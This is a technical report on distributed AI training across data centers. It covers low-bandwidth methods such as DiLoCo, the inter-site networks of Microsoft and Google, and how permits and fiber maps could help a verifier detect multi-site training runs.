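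The method has the greatest effect on Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, which needs 6,000 Tbps with synchronized training. Exchanging the same 1,152 terabits over 24 steps takes 9.6 Tbps, and using 4-bit numbers reduces that to 2.4 Tbps, which three wavelengths can carry. Nobody has published a test of DiLoCo on a model close to that size.

### Google's test across four regions

Earlier versions of DiLoCo still made all the sites finish a round together, so one slow or broken site could hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google announced in April 2026, removes this requirement. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with a full copy of the model. A central program called the syncer keeps the shared model and runs on ordinary processors.

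The learners train continuously and report their progress to the syncer. When a fragment is due, the syncer allows a short grace period, then collects the fragment from whichever learners are ready. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, calculates the outer update and sends the new fragment back. The main experiments used 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps. One fragment therefore traveled in each direction at every step, which makes the traffic fairly steady.

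Google's best-known bandwidth comparison comes from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, with one-second steps. Keeping the chips computing 95% of the time took:

- 198 Gbps with synchronized training
- 3.3 Gbps with Decoupled DiLoCo
- 0.84 Gbps with Decoupled DiLoCo and 4-bit compression

In total, traffic falls by a factor of about 236. Exchanging each fragment every 24 steps accounts for a factor of 24, and compression for about 4. The remaining factor of 2.5 probably comes from overlapping the exchange with computation. With five-second steps, the three figures fall to 40, 0.68 and 0.17 Gbps.

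The 12-billion-parameter run was a real test over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, with eight learners: three in the western United States, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight in one data center. Synchronized training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large synchronized run would have reserved more bandwidth. The test is good evidence that a small link is enough for Decoupled DiLoCo at this model size, but it provides little evidence about how the method compares with synchronized training on a suitable network.

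Decoupled DiLoCo has advantages besides saving bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, training with eight learners used 88% of the cluster's time productively, compared with 58% for a synchronized system that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. The method can also combine chips of different generations and use spare chips at sites without bandwidth reserved in advance. A company might therefore choose it even if fiber were plentiful.

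Adding a site partway through a run creates extra traffic because the site has to copy the model and the optimizer state, which together are three times the size of the parameters. The copy has to arrive within 24 steps to avoid delaying the run. In the trillion-parameter example, this adds 400 Gbps for two minutes, or three times the regular uncompressed traffic.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published low-communication training run over the ordinary internet. Independent participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system scored and rewarded contributions. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

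Each round ran 30 inner steps in 20 minutes, then took an average of 70 seconds for the exchange. The chips therefore spent about 94.5% of the time computing.

The run used SparseLoCo, a compression method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025). Each participant divides its differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so small changes can accumulate until they are large enough to send. An update is about 2 gigabytes, about 146 times smaller than the 288 gigabytes it would take with 32-bit numbers.

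Participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage and downloaded each other's updates from it. The sites had no direct connections to each other, so a run like this has no dedicated link for a verifier to find.

The reported link speeds are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. With 20 contributors, each participant downloads 19 updates, or about 37 gigabytes, which would take 10 minutes at 500 megabits per second. Finishing in 70 seconds would require about 4.3 Gbps. The numbers would fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher. Averaged over a round, though, the downloads come to about 0.24 Gbps per participant.

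The finished model did about as well as older models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense predictions, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2 70B. The models used different data and training recipes, so these results can't isolate the effect of rare synchronization, but they show that the method can produce a competent model at this scale.

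### Loss of quality with more copies

Charles and colleagues measured the quality loss most directly, by training models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters with 30 inner steps. With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9% higher than in synchronized training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two copies, the error was slightly lower than in synchronized training at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters. The outer update seems to improve training a little even with only one copy, and this can offset the harm from drift.

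Small differences in prediction error can correspond to large differences in compute. Epoch AI estimates from these results that using eight copies instead of one is like losing a third of the training compute. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 copies suggests that a run would need six times as much compute to reach the same quality.

It is unclear whether the loss disappears in large models. Training with four copies was 2.0% worse than synchronized training at 35 million parameters and 0.3% worse at 2.4 billion. The fitted curves suggest that the gap should close at a few billion parameters, but it was still 0.18% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for these two sizes instead of tuning them, which may explain the remaining gap.

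Google's later experiments are more encouraging. A 9-billion-parameter model trained using Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners averaged 68.0% on text tests, compared with 67.8% for synchronized training, and 55.3% on vision tests, compared with 56.2%. A smaller model did slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight.

For a large company, this loss could matter much more than the price of fiber, because by Epoch AI's estimate the whole network adds less than 1% to the cost of the data centers. The same extrapolation that gives a factor of six for 10,000 copies gives about 1.8 for 23 copies, one at each site in the 10-gigawatt example. With a penalty anywhere near that size, the company would lose more than it saved on fiber. DiLoCo makes much more sense with two large sites, because each site can synchronize its own chips normally and the run needs only two copies. So a verifier who finds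 only a modest link between two large sites can't rule out that they are training a model together.

### Memory limits and the compute gap

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, along with the gradients and other data used in training. A large data center can do this easily, but a small site may not have enough memory. Covenant-72B required eight high-end chips from each participant, and a much larger model would exclude most of those participants.

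*AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by dividing the model's layers into seven stages and giving each participant only one. Data then has to cross the internet for every microbatch, so the system compresses the activations about a hundredfold. Copies of the same stage occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters in the background. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Per unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a comparison system in a data center.

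All of these runs are far smaller than those of leading companies. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B is within Epoch AI's range, at about 5 × 10²³ operations by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. It starts from INTELLECT-1, which exchanged 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. Stronger compression could allow a model eight times as large, and overlapping the exchange with computation could roughly double that. Since larger models also train on more data, a model 16 times as large would use about 256 times as much computation. Some of these techniques reduce quality, and nobody has tested them together at scale.

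The harder problem is gathering enough chips. Computation in internet training runs has grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times a year for leading models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI uses two comparisons to judge how long the growth could last:

- **Folding@home**, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about the scale of GPT-4.
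- **Bitcoin** has about $30 billion of mining infrastructure. The same investment in AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a leading model in late 2025.

On this basis, the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and longer runs would raise the computation per model by a factor of 50 to 5,000. Epoch AI concludes that growth could continue for three to six years but probably won't close the gap this decade.

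This forecast concerns groups that must assemble their computing power from many owners. Kryś and colleagues treat these groups separately from large cloud companies that spread a training run over their own data centers. The cloud companies already have the chips, so the compute gap wouldn't stop them from using DiLoCo at the largest scale. Epoch AI thinks these companies are unlikely to train over the ordinary internet, because they can afford more efficient facilities. But they could use the same low-traffic methods between those facilities.

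### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reduce traffic between sites without changing how the sites synchronize. The model's attempts at its tasks are independent of one another, so a company can generate them at distant sites and update the model at one central site. The central site sends out new model weights and the other sites return the generated text, so no gradients have to travel between them.

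In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the generating sites keep working with weights that are often two to five updates old while the next version arrives. Generation also takes more chip time than updating the model, so much of the work can happen away from the training site. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a run that improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

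As a worked calculation, suppose the weights take up one terabyte, as they would for a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, and the training site sends a new version every ten minutes:

1 terabyte × 8 bits per byte / 600 seconds = 13.3 Gbps per receiving site

This is about a sixtieth of an 800 Gbps wavelength. Either sending separate copies to ten sites or sending new weights to a single site every minute would take 133 Gbps. The text coming back takes much less bandwidth, only 0.32 Gbps for a site that generates 10 million tokens per second at 4 bytes per token.

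These figures assume that all the updating happens at one site. If two sites share that work, they also have to exchange gradients or DiLoCo differences. A company also needs a starting model, and that model's original training may have required a much faster link.

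## The private networks that Microsoft, Google and others use between sites

Microsoft and Google have the best-documented private networks for training across sites. Microsoft has connected two large training sites in different states and published how much fiber it added, but it has not named a model trained on both in its announcements. Google has named two models that it trained across several data centers, but its published accounts of those runs don't include the distances between the sites or the capacity of the links.

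### Microsoft's AI WAN

A wide-area network (WAN) joins sites in different cities or regions. Microsoft calls its network for AI work the AI WAN and keeps it separate from its ordinary cloud traffic. Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers for training and running large models, and the AI WAN connects them to each other and to older supercomputers. Microsoft plans to add more Fairwater sites around the United States.

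The first two Fairwater sites are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart. A signal takes at least 11 milliseconds to make the round trip, and longer if the cable follows an indirect route. Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, a month after the Atlanta site began operating.

Buildings close to each other get a faster connection. In *Satya Nadella*, an interview and site tour by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's head of cloud and AI, Scott Guthrie, described a "one petabit network" at the Atlanta site. Fairwater 4, then under construction nearby, was to join it, and the AI WAN would carry traffic on to Wisconsin. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a single training job could use all these buildings together, though he also expected them to do other work.

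Guthrie didn't say whether one petabit per second was the capacity between two buildings or the capacity of the whole local network. If it was the capacity between two buildings in each direction, the link would need about 20 fiber pairs at Epoch AI's figure of 51.2 Tbps per pair. The link could then send the 16-terabit gradient of a trillion-parameter model in 16 milliseconds.

### Converting 120,000 fiber miles to route miles

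Microsoft's most widely quoted figure for the AI WAN is 120,000 miles of fiber, but its two announcements describe that fiber differently. According to *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft built some of it new and repurposed some it had acquired years earlier. *Infinite scale* refers to "over 120,000 new fiber miles" delivered across the United States in a year. The difference matters to a verifier because repurposing old fiber requires no digging.

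Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability* puts the company's whole network at more than 500,000 miles of fiber. If all 120,000 miles were added to the network, it grew from about 380,000 miles, or by roughly 32%. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the growth as "more than 25%". If the growth was exactly 25%, Microsoft added 100,000 miles and took the other 20,000 from fiber it already had.

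All of these figures are rounded, so the check isn't conclusive, but it suggests that most of the 120,000 miles were new to Microsoft. The fiber itself may have been older, since Microsoft could have bought or leased strands in cables that another company had installed years before.

The 120,000 miles must count individual strands, since Zayo's entire network covers only 148,000 route miles. How many route miles they cover depends on the number of strands Microsoft has along each route, which it hasn't given:

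| Microsoft's strands along each route | Route miles |
|---|---|
| 12 | 10,000 |
| 48 | 2,500 |
| 144 | 833 |
| 432 | 278 |
| 864 | 139 |

With 144 strands on every route, 120,000 fiber miles would cover 833 route miles, enough for one cable from Atlanta to Wisconsin with about 130 miles left over. With 432 strands, the fiber would cover 278 route miles, less than half the distance from Atlanta to Wisconsin. If Microsoft had 12 strands on each route, the number WhiteFiber leases between its two data centers, the fiber would cover 10,000 route miles.

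*Infinite scale* describes the fiber as spread across the United States, so the lower strand counts are more plausible as an average, though individual routes could differ greatly. The Atlanta–Wisconsin route would use 8,400 fiber miles with 12 strands and 100,800 with 144. A verifier who knows only the national total can't tell how many strands join the two sites, how much of the route is new, or how much of the fiber carries traffic.

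### The capacity between Atlanta and Wisconsin

Neither announcement gives the capacity between the two states. The nearest figure dates from May 2025, six months before Microsoft announced the link. Lockwood's engineering notes on multicluster training quote Guthrie as telling a Microsoft conference that the AI WAN supported "up to 400 terabits of network bandwidth". Guthrie was describing a network that joins many regions, so the figure can't be read as the capacity of this one route.

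*Azure networking updates* gives much larger numbers for Microsoft's whole cloud network, with more than 4 Pbps of WAN capacity and 18 Pbps overall, three times the total in mid-2024. The page mentions a dedicated AI WAN for joining chips in different regions, but doesn't give its share of the total.

It is still useful to ask what 400 Tbps could do if all of it were available between Atlanta and Wisconsin. With 5-second steps and the 5% limit on waiting, the sites would have 250 milliseconds for each exchange, of which the round trip takes 11:

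0.239 seconds × 400 Tbps = about 96 terabits

At 16 bits per number, that is the gradient of a model with 6 trillion parameters. If the exchange overlapped completely with computation, the sites could use all 5 seconds to exchange the gradient of a model with 125 trillion parameters.

Microsoft says it designed its Fairwater network to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. The gradient of a 200-trillion-parameter model would take 8 seconds to send at 400 Tbps. To train such a model across the two states, Microsoft would need more capacity, longer steps, fewer bits per number, or a method that sends less data, such as splitting the layers between sites or synchronizing less often. Microsoft doesn't say in its announcements which of these it intends to use.

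The number of fiber pairs is uncertain too. At 51.2 Tbps per pair, 400 Tbps takes eight pairs, or 16 if the distance forces Microsoft to use 400 Gbps wavelengths. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum*, a report on a talk by Microsoft network engineer Yawei Yin, says 400 Gbps is now a standard building block of the company's conventional cloud network. Even 16 pairs over 700 miles come to 22,400 fiber miles, less than a fifth of the headline figure.

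### Fiber cuts and spare routes

Yin's talk was mainly about why long links are difficult for training. Bullets, arrows, rodents, excavators and landslides have damaged Microsoft's outdoor fiber. Yin treats such failures as inevitable and says that long-haul fiber falls far short of "five nines", a common target for cloud services that allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A cut can leave every chip at both sites idle during a synchronized training run, whereas a web service can usually reroute its traffic or wait.

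An operator that wants to keep a training run going after a fiber cut needs spare capacity, preferably in a cable that follows a different path. A verifier who adds up all the fiber between two sites may therefore count capacity that exists only as a backup.

Yin also mentioned energy use, because sending a bit over a long-haul link can take orders of magnitude more energy than sending it within an AI system. Microsoft is evaluating hollow-core fiber, which guides light mostly through air instead of solid glass and has less signal loss and delay. If the light traveled at nearly its vacuum speed, the round trip between Atlanta and Wisconsin would take about 7.5 milliseconds instead of 11. This would save almost nothing in a run with 5-second steps, though it could matter for methods that send many small messages during each step.

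### What changed at Fairwater in 2026

The Wisconsin site wasn't fully running when Microsoft announced the link in November 2025. A few weeks earlier, the company had told investors that the site would come online in 2026. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft said it had connected both sites through the AI WAN. But Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, which draws on satellite images and company statements, dates the start of operations at the first building to April 16, 2026. An image from late January showed a building that looked complete but wasn't fully operational.

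The first Wisconsin building opened about five months after the link was announced. During that time, a verifier who took the link as proof of a large training run at both sites would have been wrong, or at least early. Microsoft could already use the network for other work, including jobs on the older supercomputers it connects.

Both sites were operating by July 2026. Epoch AI estimates the power of the computing equipment at 369 megawatts in Wisconsin and 636 megawatts in Atlanta (*Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*), or about 1 gigawatt in total. It estimates that the Wisconsin site has the computing power of 446,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the Atlanta site that of 769,000. If a training run used data parallelism across all of this hardware, Wisconsin would process about 37% of each batch and Atlanta about 63%. The split wouldn't affect the size of the gradient they exchange.

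Epoch AI projects that the Wisconsin site will reach 737 megawatts in early 2027 and 2,263 megawatts in May 2028, when its computing power would equal about 4.5 million H100s. If the Atlanta site stayed as it is, the two sites together would then have more than four times their July 2026 computing power. For the same model and batch size, each training step would take less than a quarter as long, so the link would need more than four times the bandwidth. Microsoft could add that bandwidth by lighting more wavelengths on its existing fiber, with no visible change along the route.

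### Google's training of Gemini across data centers

Google was training across sites two years before Microsoft announced its Fairwater link. *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's report on the first Gemini models, describes training Gemini 1.0 Ultra synchronously across groups of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers.

The report states that the latency and bandwidth of Google's network were sufficient for this method. It cites earlier papers on the network, including one on B4, the private WAN that Google has long used between its data centers. Google therefore seems to have trained Ultra over a network it had built for other purposes. A verifier who watched only for new cables might have missed the run.

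Google also reduced the bandwidth it needed by overlapping communication with computation as much as possible. Its compiler, the software that turns a training program into instructions for the chips, scheduled the exchanges in advance. The time per step varied very little. This is evidence that heavy overlap can work in a large production run, which makes the lower bandwidth estimates for synchronized training more realistic.

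Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the company used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but wouldn't say how many. He said Google spread the run to assemble more chips than the space and power at a single location allowed, and to keep it going if one location had a power problem.

When hardware failed, Google restored the run from an intact copy of the model in memory instead of loading a saved version from storage. This helped raise the share of time spent on useful new training steps from 85% to 97%. If that copy was at another site, recovery would have sent a burst of data over the link, beyond the regular exchange of gradients.

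*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later Gemini Team report, describes another synchronized training run, which used data parallelism across groups of 8,960 newer chips in multiple data centers. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. The report attributes the rest to hardware failures and to reorganizing the run around them, and doesn't list waiting for the network separately. So the links were probably not a serious bottleneck, although exchanges that overlapped with computation wouldn't appear in this breakdown.

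The evidence that Google used separate sites is weaker for Gemini 2.5 than for Ultra. Kurian said Ultra was trained across multiple sites, while the 2.5 report mentions only multiple data centers, which could be on one campus. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said that companies need to train across multiple regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". The two Gemini runs qualify his remark somewhat, because Google had already had to spread a run beyond one data center, though it may have stayed within one region.

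In 2024 SemiAnalysis identified two groups of Google campuses that were close enough together for multi-site training, one in Iowa and Nebraska and the other around Columbus, Ohio. In the first group, the campuses at Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles apart, and one in Lincoln is about 50 miles away. Fifteen miles is well within the distance over which an operator can link sites without amplifiers along the route. The Gemini reports don't link either model to these campuses, so the campuses are only plausible training locations.

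Public information on Google's later models is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists TPUs, Google's own chips, as the training hardware and describes large clusters of them, but doesn't show whether the chips were at one site or several. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, a June 2026 paper by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, still used Gemini 2.5 as its example of training over multiple data centers.

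### Google's network in 2026

In *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, Google engineering leaders Koley and Singh (2026) also give power as the reason for spreading AI work across campuses, since moving data over fiber is much easier than moving electricity.

Traffic on Google's WAN grew tenfold from 2020 to 2025, or about 58% a year. The figure covers all traffic, including that from cloud customers and Google's own services, so it doesn't show how much came from training. Google also didn't necessarily need ten times as much fiber, because newer transceivers send more data over the same fiber.

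Google says its network has more than 10 million km of land and undersea fiber, about 12 times Microsoft's 500,000 miles. The ratio is probably a poor guide to their relative capacity, because neither company specifies how it counts strands and Google's total includes long undersea routes that have little to do with training in the United States.

For training, Google has a newer network called Virgo, which connects chips within a data center and can extend to other data centers. Virgo can connect 134,000 of Google's latest training chips, with up to 47 Pbps between the two halves of the network. Google Cloud says that these chips can all be in a single data center and that Virgo can connect more than a million across multiple sites into one training cluster. At 134,000 per data center, a million chips would need at least eight. A separate Google Cloud announcement gives a limit of 960,000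 chips across sites for customers who use graphics processors instead of Google's TPUs.

These statements describe what the equipment can do and don't report a training run of that size. They also don't give the capacity between sites. Carrying 47 Pbps between two distant sites would take about 918 fiber pairs, roughly the average number on a route in Zayo's new program. Google is unlikely to provide that much, because each site can combine its gradients internally and exchange only the totals. Google has also trained over far smaller links with Decoupled DiLoCo, as Douillard describes.

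### OpenAI and Meta

According to Lockwood, OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5. A paper on the power consumption of training describes jobs that fill most of a data center "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". Data centers on the same grid could be next to each other or hundreds of miles apart, since one grid, the Eastern Interconnection, serves both Wisconsin and Georgia.

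Meta's published work concerns shorter distances. Li and colleagues describe training runs that use 100,000 chips across neighboring buildings, which a verifier could find without tracing any long-distance fiber. High packet loss on the links between Meta's regions is one reason it might hesitate to train across regions.

### Equipment sold for training across sites

A company no longer has to design all of its own equipment for multi-site training. NVIDIA sells Spectrum-XGS Ethernet, which extends its Spectrum-X data center network to other buildings or distant sites. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric*, a product page from August 2026, lists three main functions: adjusting how fast chips send data according to the network's layout, controlling delays, and measuring performance from end to end.

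NVIDIA claims that Spectrum-XGS makes communication between data centers 1.9 times as fast, as measured with NCCL, its software for exchanging data between chips. The effect on a whole training run could be much smaller, because it depends on how much time the chips spend waiting for these exchanges. If they wait 5 hours for every 100 hours they compute, making the exchanges 1.9 times as fast cuts the wait to 2.6 hours and shortens the run by about 2.3%.

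Lockwood reports that NVIDIA proposed new code that lets NCCL account for which data center each chip is in, and considers this a strong sign that multi-site training is becoming mainstream. The proposal shows that NVIDIA expects demand, but the product page doesn't name a customer or describe a particular run, so the proposal is weak evidence of how many companies train this way.

This kind of equipment could be a more specific clue than fiber, because ordinary cloud traffic doesn't need it, but a verifier would have to check which product a company bought. For example, Converge Digest's *Microsoft Deploys Spectrum-X Ethernet and Blackwell GPUs at Fairwater* reports that Microsoft is installing Spectrum-X switches at its Fairwater sites. The basic Spectrum-X product connects chips within a data center, so its presence doesn't show that Microsoft uses NVIDIA's long-distance version between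 Atlanta and Wisconsin.

Other vendors, such as WhiteFiber's supplier DriveNets, serve the same market. Google sells its cloud customers private connections made of 400 Gbps links, in steps of 3.2 Tbps up to a petabit per second or more, and markets them partly for moving training data. Koley and Singh calculate that a petabyte takes 22.2 hours to transfer at 100 Gbps and 0.7 hours at 3.2 Tbps. The 3.2 Tbps rate also happens to be the bandwidth that two sites would need to train a trillion-parameter model with 5-second steps and complete overlap. A verifier couldn't tell from such a link's capacity alone whether it was for delivering data or exchanging gradients.

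### Confirmed runs and stated capabilities

The table separates runs that companies or researchers have reported from capabilities they have only described. A dash means the accounts discussed here give no figure. The table doesn't cover Amazon, Oracle, xAI or the large Chinese cloud companies, so their absence doesn't show whether they train across sites.

| Operator and link | Distance | Disclosed capacity | Joint training |
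|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Atlanta to Wisconsin | About 700 miles | — for this route; up to 400 Tbps for the whole AI WAN in May 2025 | Sites connected; joint training is the stated purpose, but the announcements name no model |
| Microsoft, neighboring buildings near Atlanta | — | "One petabit" | Said to be possible |
| Google, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | — | — | Confirmed across multiple sites |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | — | — | Confirmed across data centers, possibly on one campus |
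| Google, Virgo | — | 47 Pbps within one network; — between sites | Said to be possible for over a million chips |
| Google, Decoupled DiLoCo | Four US regions | 2 to 5 Gbps | Confirmed for a 12-billion-parameter research model |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | — | — | Confirmed across clusters |
| Meta, between buildings | — | — | Confirmed between buildings |
| NVIDIA, Chicago to Ashburn | About 1,000 km | — | Confirmed in a test with a 340-billion-parameter model |
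| WhiteFiber, two data centers | 83 km | 136 Tbps in one direction | Confirmed in a test |
| GeoPipe, three regions with Huawei chips | 120 km | 3.2 Tbps | Confirmed in a test with 64 chips |

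## What new fiber construction leaves in view

A company that builds a long-distance fiber route in the United States usually has to tell public agencies where the cable will go years before it carries any data. A verifier can often use these filings to learn the cable's path, who is building it and where the amplifiers will stand. It is much harder to learn who will use the fiber and for what purpose.

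### Records from survey to first light

The table follows a typical build. The details vary by state because each state sets its own laws on rights of way, which are permissions to run cable across someone else's land.

| Stage | What it leaves | Who has it | Whether outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and survey | Route announcements, survey crews | The builder | Mostly just what the builder publishes |
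| Rights of way | Applications and agreements for each stretch of land | Land agencies, highway departments, railways, private owners | Usually on public land, less often on private land |
| Environmental review | Route maps, public comments, a decision | Federal or state agency | Yes, usually online |
| Local permits | Permits for road crossings and buildings | Counties and cities | Usually, but in many separate offices |
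| Notice before digging | A request to mark buried pipes and cables, then paint and flags on the ground | The state's 811 call center and the owners of nearby lines | The marks, but usually not the request |
| Trenching | Plows, drills, disturbed soil, access vaults | — | Yes, while the work lasts |
| Amplifiers | Small buildings with power connections | Planning offices, electric utilities | Yes |
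| Entry to the data center | A branch cable from the main route | The carrier, the data center's owner, sometimes a city | Work in public streets, but rarely work on private land |
| First light | Lasers and other equipment at each end | The carrier or its customer | No, unless one of them announces it |

Construction across federal land leaves the fullest record. According to Compute Law Blog's *Long haul and middle mile fiber for AI data centers*, the builder submits a standard form, the SF-299, and a development plan. The agency has 270 days to grant or refuse permission, but it first has to finish any environmental review the project requires. An environmental assessment often takes more than a year, and a full environmental impact statement can take two years or longer.

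Details of a new fiber line can become public early, as they did for a 450-mile underground line between Reno and Las Vegas. In July 2022, when the federal review was only beginning, *new fiber optic line that will run through county proposed* (2022), an article in the local Mineral County Independent-News, gave the name of the builder, Vero Fiber Networks, the highways the line would follow, and the depth of the conduit, about 42 inches. The Bureau of Land Management's official notice, *BLM opens public scoping for the Reno to Las Vegas Fiber Optic Project*, listed the eight counties along the route and invited comments. Outsiders do read these files, and in January 2024 the Desert Tortoise Council (2024), a conservation group, sent the agency comments on its preliminary assessment.

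The Nevada line needed nine amplifier buildings, about one every 45 miles (72 km). These buildings may be the most useful evidence for a verifier, because they stay visible after grass has covered the trench. A row of them at regular intervals also suggests a long-haul route rather than a local one. Later changes to a line also create records, such as the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues Decision for Fiber Optic Line*, which authorized new power and fiber connections for two of Vero's amplifier sites and the construction of two more, in Hawthorne and Tonopah.

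Outside federal land, a county may publish the notice. The Imperial County Planning & Development Services Department's *Notice of Intent* (2024) gives the street address of an "unmanned fiber hut" that Zayo wanted to build in southern California. But a verifier standing outside such a hut can't tell how many wavelengths pass through it, or whose they are.

Some projects get a lighter review, though this doesn't necessarily keep them out of the record. For a line between Carson City and three smaller Nevada communities, the agency used a shortcut called a categorical exclusion, and still posted its decision (the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues decision for Sky Fiber Internet*). Something similar happened with the Prineville–Reno section of the western line that Zayo finished in 2025:

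- **October 2020:** Zayo applied to California's utility regulator for permission to build.
- **March 2022:** The federal government published the Bureau of Land Management's *Zayo Prineville–Reno Fiber-Optic Project Environmental Assessment* (2022).
- **August 2023:** The California Public Utilities Commission (2023) approved the application and exempted the project from state environmental review.
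- **November 2025:** Zayo announced that the whole route was complete.

Despite the exemption, anyone can look up the project in CEQAnet, California's public database. The entry, *SCH Number 2021030143*, gives the section's length (433.8 miles), the three California counties it crosses and the digging methods. A verifier who had followed these filings would have known about the line five years before it opened.

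Nevada and Oregon are favorable cases because the federal government owns so much of their land. A route from Atlanta to Wisconsin would cross far less federal land and would probably leave hundreds of small local files instead of one large federal one. Many routes also need agreements with hundreds of private landowners, and a verifier may not be able to see the terms.

New fiber is also becoming less distinctive as evidence, because carriers are laying so much of it. The Fiber Broadband Association (2025), a trade group, forecasts that U.S. construction of very large data centers will reach 225 a year by 2032. According to Compute Law Blog, the association estimates that 214 million more fiber miles will be required by 2029, on top of 159 million in 2024. Only 38 million of the added miles would be on new long-haul routes. Another 66 million would connect new data centers to the backbone,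 and 109 million would go along existing routes, where a builder can often use conduit already in the ground.

### Maps made from public records

Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (*InterTubes*, 2015) used records like these to map the long-haul fiber of the continental United States. They began with detailed cable maps published by nine companies and checked the routes against permits, environmental studies and other documents. In this way they identified 512 conduits, the pipes or trenches that hold the cables.

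Eleven more companies published only the cities they connected. For these, the researchers assumed that each link followed the nearest known road or railway, then searched for documents that would confirm or correct the path. To find Sprint's cable between Los Angeles and San Francisco, for example, they searched the web for the two cities, the company names and the abbreviation for a long-term fiber contract, and found an agency filing showing that Sprint shared the route with AT&T, CenturyLink, Level 3 and Verizon.

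The finished map had 273 cities and 542 conduits, and it took four years to compile, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. It showed that the companies shared most of the conduits. The last eleven networks added 1,153 links but only 30 new conduits. About 90% of all conduits held fiber for at least two of the 20 companies, 63% for at least three and 54% for at least four. Twelve conduits held fiber for more than 17 of the companies.

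This sharing helps a verifier because a single filing can reveal several companies' routes. But it also makes a conduit between two sites weak evidence about any one company, and often lets a company pull new cable through a conduit someone else installed.

Public records also omit many of the companies that use a conduit. The map showed 18 companies with fiber between Portland and Seattle. Durairajan and colleagues compared it with traceroutes, which list the equipment that internet traffic passes through, and inferred that 13 more companies used the same conduit. An AI company that leases fiber for a private network might not appear in either source, because its traffic does not have to cross the public internet.

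The gaps are largest on long routes, which matter most for distant training sites. *InterTubes* had no confirmed path for about 6% of its links, but *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) calculates that those links make up 33% of the total distance. For the links with known paths, the median conduit was 20% longer than a straight line between its ends. A verifier who knows only where two sites are can use that figure to roughly estimate the cable's length.

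A later project, *iGDB* (Anderson, Salamatian and colleagues, 2022), covers far more of the world with less precision. It combines public databases into a map of 29,220 facilities in 210 countries and 8,834 land and undersea links. The software saves dated copies of its sources, so a user can look for links that have appeared since an earlier copy. But many operators treat the exact path of their fiber as a security matter, so the land routes on the map are guesses that follow the shortest path along known rights of way. The map is therefore useful for finding out which cities have a link, but not for locating the cable itself.

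Sahoo and Acharya (2026) point out in *Disjoint in Name Only* that complete information on physical paths is still unavailable outside the carriers. They tested whether internet routing data could reveal part of what the records leave out. If two networks depend on the same cable, a cut should make both withdraw routes at about the same time. They looked at 12 pairs of networks during known incidents and never found both withdrawing routes in the same minute, while a control that shifted the timing at random produced a coincidence 44% of the time. At least in this simple form, the method can't replace permits and maps.

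Transect, which sells site data to developers, now offers a map of about 500,000 miles of fiber that shows who owns each line and whether it is lit, dark or a mix of both. NLR, a US national laboratory, has published a map of data centers, power lines and fiber networks together, *Data Center Infrastructure in the United States, November 2025* (2025). A verifier starting today would have much less to assemble by hand than the *InterTubes* researchers did, though *InterTubes* found the data sources of the commercial maps of its time unclear.

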